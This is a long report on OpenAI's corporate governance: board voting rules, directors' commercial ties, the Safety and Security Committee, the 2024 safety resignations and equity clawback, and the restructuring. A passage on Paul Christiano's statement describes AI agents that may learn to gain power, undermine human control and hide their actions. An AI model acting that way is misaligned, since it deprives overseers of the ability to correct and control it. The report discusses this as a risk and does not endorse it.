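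If the Foundation can remove a company director by simple majority, those seven could remove one of the three dissenters from the company's board, leaving seven nonemployee directors. Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so the same five votes would then be enough, without the Foundation having to appoint anyone new.

Four company directors could also dismiss Altman if Kolter and Christiano joined them. Together they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes, enough to remove two dissenters. The four would then make up exactly two-thirds of the six remaining nonemployee directors. On this reading, six Foundation directors are still enough to dismiss Altman, as they were under the old rule, provided they are willing to remove colleagues first.

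The weak point in this plan is that the memorandum gives the Foundation's board the power to remove company directors without specifying how many votes are needed. If the Foundation's current rules require more than a simple majority, six votes would not be enough. According to The Economist, the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members of their own board, but that was a different power in a much older document.

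The process could also be too slow. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and might well decide that removing several directors to force out a chief executive is such a change. Any delay would give Altman time to rally staff and investors. The dissenters would keep their seats on the Foundation's board and could argue their case from there. The 2023 directors had the votes they needed and still lost within five days, so a plan that requires two rounds of voting, with the board openly split, looks even riskier.

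The reported rule does not require a two-thirds vote for smaller steps, such as rejecting a budget or ordering an investigation. The California memorandum also requires the company to have an audit and risk committee, a compensation committee, and a nominating and governance committee. Each must be made up only of independent directors, so Altman cannot sit on the committee responsible for pay. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed. If the committees do exist, directors have several legal ways to resist Altman that are much easier to use than dismissing him.

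### What a stock market listing could change

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation would keep its control if OpenAI went public, which the company's leaders have been considering for 2027. The company would still need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights or to create most kinds of new shares with voting rights on directors.

A listing can therefore take away the Foundation's control only if the Foundation's board consents. This would be a strong safeguard if the Foundation had a separate board, but most of the people who would have to refuse are also company directors responsible for making the listing succeed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing, and to publish any written approval the Foundation gives for one.

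Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake but leave its right to appoint directors unchanged. Other shareholders could then remove a director slightly more easily. For example, if new investors received 10% of the company, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%, and opponents of a director would need about 87% of the other shares instead of 90%. Winning that many votes from a large number of scattered public shareholders could be harder than persuading a few big private investors.

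If OpenAI listed its shares, more shareholders could sue the board. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, investors need 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. That stake would be worth about $10 billion at the valuation used for the restructuring, which put the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Investors could sue because they thought the board was neglecting the mission or because they thought it was neglecting their returns. The second group would have a weaker case on safety and security, since the charter requires directors to ignore investors' returns on those issues.

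A listing should also make some of the missing documents public. American securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to file its charter, bylaws and material contracts with its prospectus. The bylaws would show how the vote to dismiss Altman works. The SSC's contract would also become public if OpenAI's lawyers judged it material.

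## How independent are the directors, and what help do they have?

These powers constrain Altman only if the directors are willing to use them and learn in time that they should. Six of the eleven directors have business interests connected to OpenAI or its market, and nine sit on both boards. The directors also have no publicly known staff of their own to help them oversee the company.

### Who has joined and left since 2023

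The rebuilt board began with Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. In March 2024, when Altman regained his seat, OpenAI added three directors with experience running large organisations. They were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

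Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined that June to advise on cybersecurity. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of AI models, joined in August. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joined in January 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to spend heavily on data centres.

Two directors have left. Altman hired Simo in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business, and she had left the board by the October restructuring. Summers resigned that November, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither is known to have fallen out with Altman, so their departures reveal little about how this board handles dissent.

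David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Dina linked their arrival to OpenAI's possible stock market listing, while the OpenAI Foundation emphasised their philanthropic work and experience of leading global institutions. Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. The Foundation did not explain who had proposed any of the three or whether Altman had a say in choosing them.

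### What ties the current directors have

Most of the ties in this table come from a list that Not For Private Gain compiled in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined. *OpenAI Report Card* is the source for D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker. OpenAI named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman to the SSC in September 2024, and we assume here that they are still members.

| Director | Boards | Known committees | Reported commercial ties |
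|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Both (chair) | None | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | None | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | SSC | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer; owns Cerebras shares |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | None | Runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion AI data centre fund |
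| David Vélez | Both | None | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Audit (reported chair) | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | SSC | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | SSC | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | SSC (chair) | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | SSC | None reported; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

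Vélez's and Vince's ties to OpenAI seem less worrying than some of the others. Nubank and BNY are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, but a customer wants cheap, reliable models and gains nothing when OpenAI's share price rises. OpenAI's products are probably a small part of either bank's costs, so Vélez and Vince could annoy Altman without much harm to their banks.

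Taylor and D'Angelo have more to lose. Sierra's whole product depends on AI models, and *OpenAI Report Card* describes the company as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Poe gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI and other developers. Altman's managers could hurt both companies by raising OpenAI's prices or delaying their access to new models.

D'Angelo's history is the best evidence that a tie like this need not make a director compliant. He was already running Quora and Poe when he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Poe is OpenAI's customer but also competes with ChatGPT for users, so his interest in it could bias him either for or against OpenAI's management.

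D'Angelo's Cerebras shares, by contrast, could gain value when OpenAI spends more. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. If D'Angelo took part in approving it, he was voting on a deal that could make him richer. Ogunlesi's interest is in the AI market as a whole. A slowdown in AI development could hurt his firm's data centre fund, even if there were good safety reasons to slow down.

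### What "independent" can mean

If an independent director is simply one who does not work for OpenAI, ten of the eleven qualify. Altman is the only exception.

If independence also requires having no financial tie to OpenAI or its market, the number of independent directors falls to five: Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman, Kolter and Christiano. Christiano's case is slightly uncertain because neither he nor the Foundation said whether he kept any equity from his years at OpenAI.

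Kolter and Christiano are the only directors with no duty to the company's investors. The other nine are also directors of the company, so they must consider shareholders' returns in all decisions except those about safety and security. They must therefore weigh returns when deciding on budgets, fundraising and the terms of a stock market listing, all of which can affect how fast OpenAI develops its models.

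Kolter and Christiano are therefore the only directors who meet all of these standards, and neither has a vote on the company's board. Six of that board's nine voting members have commercial ties. Directors with such ties already held four of the seven seats before July 2026, when Vélez and Vince, who also have them, were appointed.

Dismissing Altman reportedly requires the votes of six of the eight nonemployee directors. Only three of the eight have no listed business interests in OpenAI or its market, so at least three directors who do have such interests would have to vote against him. They might well do so if they thought he was damaging the company, but they seem less likely to dismiss a commercially successful chief executive for neglecting the mission.

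### Are such ties unusual?

The restructuring agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement. It accepts that OpenAI would easily comply if only employees were disqualified. If every listed tie disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent, two short of a majority. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses or the names of the directors it considers independent.

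Boards normally judge their own members' independence, and most large companies accept some business ties. The New York Stock Exchange asks boards to make this judgment but sets a limit. A director cannot count as independent if he works for a firm whose payments to or from the listed company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

This rule is looser for directors from big firms. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could spend up to $400 million a year on OpenAI's products, and its chief executive would still count as independent. For a start-up with $150 million in revenue, the limit would be $3 million. Vélez and Vince would probably pass, while the result for Taylor and D'Angelo would depend on how much Sierra and Quora pay OpenAI. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI while it is unlisted. Even after a listing, the exchange's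 rules might not require OpenAI to have a majority of independent directors, because they exempt companies that a single shareholder controls. The restructuring agreements would still require an independent majority.

Directors who know the industry may also supervise better. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for checking OpenAI's finances. Taylor called Vince's and Vélez's experience "invaluable" as OpenAI serves more businesses. A director whose own company uses AI every day may also notice when managers exaggerate what a model can do. Research on friendly boards suggests that a chief executive may tell such directors more.

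But OpenAI can get expertise without the ties. Nakasone knows cybersecurity, Seligman knows corporate law and Kolter knows machine learning, and Not For Private Gain lists no commercial tie for any of them. The comparison with ordinary companies is also limited, because their shareholders usually want growth and a director who runs a customer's business seldom has reason to oppose it. OpenAI's directors may have to give up growth for the mission, and that is when a stake in the AI market is most likely to affect their judgment.

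Public evidence exists for only one of the three committees that the agreements reserve for independent directors. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said Vince would chair the audit committee. The Foundation did not mention this when it announced his appointment. If the report is right and the committee meets the independence requirement, the company's board must have judged Vince independent even though his bank is a customer.

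The compensation and nominating committees remain unconfirmed. They matter more for Altman because they would normally set his pay and choose board candidates.

### Nine people on both boards

At the time of the restructuring, all nine of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Now nine of the Foundation's eleven directors do, so its directors are still mostly supervising themselves.

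Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. He said this when the restructuring was announced, about six months before Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested delays to models. That testimony is some evidence of the kind Weissman said was missing, but it concerns the SSC, not the Foundation's full board.

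The SSC overlaps with the company's board too. The restructuring agreements bar only the SSC's chair from being a company director. If the members named in 2024 are still in place, three of the SSC's five members are also company directors, including D'Angelo, whose own company is a major OpenAI customer. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need one of those three to agree to halt a release by majority vote.

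Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on how their two sets of duties differ. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach it, so a company manager helps teach directors when they should put the mission before the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI how directors have handled actual conflicts between the two roles and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

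Still, members of a completely separate Foundation board would know less about the business and depend more on managers for information. Kolter and Christiano partly avoid this problem because they attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

### Why Christiano joined

OpenAI appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, which puts the gap at six weeks, describes the timing as a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The deadline alone would explain why OpenAI appointed someone that autumn, but not why the board chose a prominent researcher who thinks AI could soon cause a catastrophe, when a less outspoken person would also have met the requirement.

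He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop a method for training models on human feedback. After leaving in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation says he will remain a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. In that job, he will take no part in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

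In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that there is now a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, each improvement will produce more and better automated researchers, which can then make further improvements. He thinks this cycle might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects this would produce superintelligent systems. OpenAI has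 predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's estimate ranges from several months to several years.

Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, and Christiano worries that agents may learn to pursue reward in ways that include gaining power, undermining human control and hiding what they have done. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this risk is not just theoretical. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it and that most people could die.

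Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. But he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He said he was encouraged that the other SSC members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues seriously.

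In November 2026, California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes his sentence warning of the near-term risk of losing control, without naming him.

Christiano's statement is good evidence that the Foundation's board now has a member willing to criticise OpenAI in public. It cannot show whether he has changed any decision. To change one, he would need votes from other directors and enough help to check what managers tell him.

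### Part-time directors without a known staff

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. They oversee a company that trains and tests models continuously and makes safety decisions based on technical details that few outsiders can judge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support the committee or otherwise oversee the company. The Foundation could have such staff without OpenAI announcing them, but the hires OpenAI has announced are for other work.

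The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. It named a chief financial officer, a director of operations and people to run its grant programmes. One of the programme heads, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its work on "AI resilience". This is the programme closest to safety, but it funds outside projects rather than supervising OpenAI.

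The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March. Inside Philanthropy called this "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made", and the post was still empty in mid-2026. Not For Private Gain reported in September that it remained vacant, and no appointment appears to have been made by early December. The Foundation therefore has no full-time leader who could ask the company for information between board meetings or build an oversight staff.

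Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that he may not see a need for such a staff. When a lawyer asked him in May 2026 whether the nonprofit had employees dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not, according to Not For Private Gain. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

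Taylor was answering a question about research, and Not For Private Gain agrees that the nonprofit's job is not to do safety research itself. It objects that he credited the company with ensuring safety and left out the Foundation's duty to oversee it. The omission is striking because Taylor chairs both boards, though one answer in court may not reflect his full view of the Foundation's role. When Christiano joined four months later, the Foundation's announcement described the SSC as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

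Lack of money does not explain the lack of staff. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, and the Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year. Twenty technical specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of that $1 billion. The Foundation can also require the company to lend it employees for free, but they would be checking the work of managers they would later return to.

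Without its own specialists, the SSC depends largely on what OpenAI's safety teams choose to bring to it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how staff now review a model at each stage from training to release. Under this process, an internal advisory group "may" review staff decisions and the SSC may oversee them. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to sending the SSC any particular decision, though it could simply mean that routine decisions stay with staff.

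## How did the board respond to the 2024 safety resignations and the equity clawback?

The rebuilt board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety research had just resigned, and the news site Vox had found that OpenAI was threatening to cancel departing employees' equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. The committee's first members included Altman and five of his employees. By mid-September, it consisted of four outside directors.

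| Date in 2024 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Management | Disbanded the Superalignment team as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| 17 May | Vox | Reported the exit terms |
| 18 May | Management | Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity |
| 22 May | Management | Released most former staff from the ban on criticism, as Vox published its findings from the documents |
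| 28 May | Board | Created the SSC with Altman as a member |
| 30 May | Board | Taylor and Summers defended Altman in The Economist |
| 4 June | Current and former staff | Published a letter asking for a "right to warn" |
| 1 July | Whistleblowers | Wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| 22 July | Five senators | Sent Altman questions about safety and exit terms |
| 8 August | Board | Appointed Zico Kolter as a director and SSC member |
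| 16 September | Board | Re-formed the SSC without Altman |

Four of these eleven entries are acts of the board, and none of the four changed the exit terms.

### The safety researchers who left

Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then backed his return, led the Superalignment team with Leike. The team worked on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after creating it and moved some members to other groups, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024).

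In publicly explaining his departure, Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time before they reached "a breaking point".

OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team in 2023. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI told lawmakers that it had promised the computing power to safety work across the company over several years, not to one team. Even on that account, the directors had reason to ask how much safety researchers were getting. It is not publicly known whether they asked.

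The directors may not have been well placed to judge the company's answer to the resignations. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported. None of the directors in office when Leike left was an AI safety researcher, and the first, Kolter, joined in August.

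### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI's employees often get most of their pay as equity. Once it has vested, meaning they have worked long enough to earn it, they assume it is theirs. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents in which OpenAI treated vested equity as something it could still take away.

Suppose an engineer called Priya resigned in early 2024 with vested equity worth $2 million. On the terms that Vox described, this is what could happen:

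1. OpenAI sends her a letter. To keep her equity, she must sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, within 60 days.
2. The agreement that OpenAI gives her to sign goes further. It forbids her to criticise the company for the rest of her life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement exists, according to a passage of Vox's first report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted.
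3. The offer expires after seven days. She asks for two more weeks to find a lawyer, and an OpenAI representative replies that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. If she signs, she keeps the $2 million, but she can lose it all if she later breaks the agreement.
5. If she refuses and hires a lawyer, OpenAI may switch to a different threat. She can keep the equity, but she cannot take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff and former staff can turn their equity into cash.

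Priya gets nothing new for signing, because OpenAI is offering her equity she has already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The threat in step 5 is nearly as powerful as the first threat. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so without tender offers Priya might own $2 million of equity for years and be unable to sell any of it. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken her equity.

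Altman and OpenAI both said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat could still pressure employees to sign. If Priya thought there was a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel her equity, refusing to sign would cost her $200,000 on average. Vox found that most former employees gave in.

The terms also threatened the board's access to information. Former employees know how OpenAI works and no longer answer to Altman, so they are among the few people who could tell directors or the public things that managers would rather keep quiet. Even current staff may have had trouble reaching the board. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #8* summarises an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired. Aschenbrenner said that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about the risk of espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning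 for it. This is one side's account, and the memo may have gone to the 2023 board.

### Who signed the documents

| Document | Relevant terms | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Former staff lose vested equity if they do not sign a release within 60 days; OpenAI can cancel the equity of anyone it dismisses, and can decide who sells in tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |
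| Separation letter | Departing staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Departing staff promise silence in return for equity they already have | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox reported that all three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were his. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer.

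Altman may have known about the terms and misled his staff, or he may have signed a long legal document without reading it closely. His signature alone doesn't show which. Either possibility should have concerned a board that had reinstated him after the previous directors accused him of a lack of candour.

Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, managers knew about the problem in April. If they told the directors, the directors either left the terms in place or were waiting for a fix when Vox published its report. If not, the directors learned from the press that their company was threatening its former staff. OpenAI has not said which happened.

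The rebuilt board inherited the terms, although OpenAI was still using them months after the board took office. D'Angelo and Altman are the only members of the rebuilt board who were also directors in April 2023. Altman signed the incorporation documents as chief executive, and it is unclear whether D'Angelo or any other director saw them.

### What management changed

In his first apology, Altman promised not to cancel vested equity, but he did not release anyone from a non-disparagement agreement they had already signed. On 22 May, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kwon repeated this exception in a letter to senators that summer, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says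 Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

Vox called this a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI had not promised to let everyone sell. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". *OpenAI Exodus*, a post published during the controversy, argued that all staff needed a written, unconditional right to sell in future tender offers. Without one, someone like Priya could be free to criticise OpenAI but still worry that she couldn't cash in her $2 million.

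Altman, Kwon and company spokespeople made all of these statements. The directors may have ordered the change in private, but none of them claimed credit for it. Other pressures were strong enough to explain the change. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" among staff, whose equity was subject to the same terms, and OpenAI needed to keep hiring people who would accept equity as pay.

### A committee with Altman on it

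The board first acted publicly on 28 May, when OpenAI (2024) announced that Taylor would chair the SSC and that D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman would be its other directors. The employees who ran five areas of OpenAI's work would also sit on it: Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (research). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the full board.

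Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, five of them under Altman. Such a committee would have understood the technical details better than outside directors. But Leike had just accused OpenAI's leaders of neglecting safety, and the board asked those leaders to help examine the charge. Fortune pointed out on the day of the announcement that Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny.

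The membership changed during the review. Paul Nakasone joined in June, and Kolter joined in August, the day OpenAI announced his appointment to the board. Schulman left OpenAI early that month, Fortune reported, before the 90 days were up.

OpenAI published the results on 16 September, 111 days after the review began. The full board also had to consider them in that time. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the SSC was becoming an "independent Board oversight committee", with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. It did not mention that Altman, Taylor and the employees had left the committee. Readers had to compare the two lists of names or see a news report such as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

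The committee also gained power. In May it could only make recommendations, but from September it would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The restructuring agreements later preserved this authority.

The safety committee lost its technical insiders in the reorganization. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations, and it would have regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called it "(almost) independent". The qualification seems fair, because all four members were OpenAI directors who relied on the company for most of their information.

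The 90-day review produced recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a common framework for approving models. None dealt with exit agreements or how worried employees could reach the board, the problems Vox had exposed a few days before the review began.

### The directors' reply to their predecessors

Two days before the board created the SSC, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman and cited his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). That week Toner also said in an interview that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said this happened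 after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Fortune reported.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a blog post with readers' comments, reproduces the main passages. The two directors rejected the claims about events at OpenAI and cited the WilmerHale review, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They agreed with their predecessors that AI needs effective regulation, but regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" the review had examined.

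The blog post argues that this reply barely contradicts Toner. Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers and business partners. Toner complained that Altman had misled the board, which is not on that list. One commenter defended the directors, arguing that WilmerHale presumably found no lies to the board, since such lies would surely require a chief executive's removal and WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not. The commenter also noted that neither Toner nor McCauley had published evidence of an outright lie.

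The defence is partly persuasive, but WilmerHale's published summary did not explain the breakdown in trust. Altman's good behaviour since his return is weak evidence of how he behaved before it. As another commenter pointed out, a chief executive who has just been dismissed and reinstated would be expected to be open with the new directors at first, however he had treated the old ones.

The timing matters more for judging the rebuilt board. Taylor and Summers praised Altman's openness eight days after Vox reported that he had signed documents containing terms he said he did not know about. They may have asked him about the signatures and received a convincing explanation, but if so, they could have shared it with the former employees who had been threatened with losing their equity. Vouching for him so soon also made it harder for the board to credibly investigate his role.

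### Staff, whistleblowers and senators

Many of OpenAI's critics took their concerns outside the company that summer. On 4 June, current and former employees published an open letter calling on AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about safety risks despite non-disclosure agreements. Whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the SEC, the American securities regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked the agency to investigate the earlier agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to fix them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

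The complaint raised a different legal problem from the one Vox had exposed. SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting possible violations to the agency. A company that later released former employees from a ban on public criticism could still have broken those rules while the ban was in force. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley as saying that OpenAI's policies appeared to have "a chilling effect" on whistleblowers.

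Members of Congress then asked several questions that a board might have asked. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman who OpenAI's whistleblowing channels reported to, and whether the company planned to include independent experts in governance bodies such as the SSC. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of any revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities.

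Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) sent a further letter. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), they asked for information about five matters by 22 August, including OpenAI's phone line for staff concerns, employees' comments on the staff handbook, and its audit committee and conflicts of interest.

The lawmakers addressed these letters to Altman, not to Taylor. Kwon, who had signed the separation letter, answered at least one of them for OpenAI. He cited the review by the SSC, on which Altman still sat, as evidence that the company was improving its safeguards.

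### Did the board find out who approved the clawback?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any board inquiry into who approved the terms, and its May and September posts about the SSC do not mention one. The directors could have investigated privately, and a company facing a complaint to the SEC has legal reasons to keep such work confidential. But the rebuilt board had shown it could commission an outside investigation and publish a summary. It could have asked who drafted the clauses, who chose the seven-day deadline, and who told a former employee he could not sell his equity. Vox could not establish who had authorised that threat.

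Press coverage of *Musk v. Altman* also seems to contain no testimony about the clawback. Musk's lawyers had a motive to raise it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner and criticism from earlier in his career. Reporters quote only a small part of the testimony in a long trial, so the transcripts may mention the clawback.

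### Did the board correct itself or react to the press?

In the board's favour, within less than four months it removed Altman, the chief executive, from the committee overseeing his work, appointed a safety researcher to chair the committee and gave the committee power to delay model launches. Altman lost some influence over launches as a result. The change lasted, since OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general a year later built on it.

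But the board itself created the conflict of interest. The directors put Altman on the committee less than two weeks after Leike resigned, when the objection to appointing him was already obvious. They reversed the decision in September.

Every step the board took also followed bad publicity, though this does not prove that the publicity caused them. The senators wrote to ask about independent experts only 17 days before Kolter joined. Finding a new director usually takes longer, so the board had probably approached him before the letter arrived. It is harder to rule out that the resignations in May prompted his appointment.

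After the board learned of the clawback, it left the remedy to the managers who had signed the documents, and two directors publicly vouched for Altman. That conduct is better evidence of a weak board than its acting on a press report, because part-time directors cannot see everything that managers do.

The September reform would be good evidence that the board constrained Altman if he had opposed it, but there is no public sign that he did. OpenAI said the plan for an independent committee came from the SSC, and it had not announced Altman's departure from the SSC before it published the plan. He may have supported the change, or even proposed it, to answer his critics while giving up little. He kept his seat on the full board, which shared oversight of launches. Testimony that he had tried to stay on the committee would make it much more likely that the reform was imposed on him.

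Managers also kept their control over the safety teams. On 25 September, nine days after the reform, Altman announced a new mission alignment team. OpenAI later disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. The reform announcement gave the SSC oversight of how OpenAI develops and releases models, but did not mention any right for the SSC to be consulted before managers close a safety team or cut its computing power.

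## Did the board shape the 2025 restructuring or approve management's plan?

When the SSC became an independent committee in September 2024, it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's whole business. Three months later, OpenAI proposed ending that control. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, and the nonprofit still chooses the company's directors. OpenAI presented both the proposal and its withdrawal as the board's decisions. Public evidence suggests that the attorneys general of California and Delaware did more than the directors to cause the reversal.

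### The plan to end nonprofit control

Altman said in September 2024 that the board had been considering a new structure for almost a year. It is not publicly known who first suggested one, but investors soon had strong influence over the decision. In October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years.

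OpenAI published its plan on 27 December, and no director is known to have objected. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business itself. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, then hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Altman defended the change in OpenAI's structure in *Musk v. Altman*, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios. OpenAI needs outside money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

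But a need for money doesn't explain why the December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has raised $122 billion with the nonprofit still legally in charge. If the board had pressed managers on this point in 2024, it might have learned that investors would accept nonprofit control. Perhaps investors accept it only because they expect the Foundation's directors to use it sparingly, but even then the nonprofit didn't need to give up as much control as the plan proposed.

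### Musk's bid

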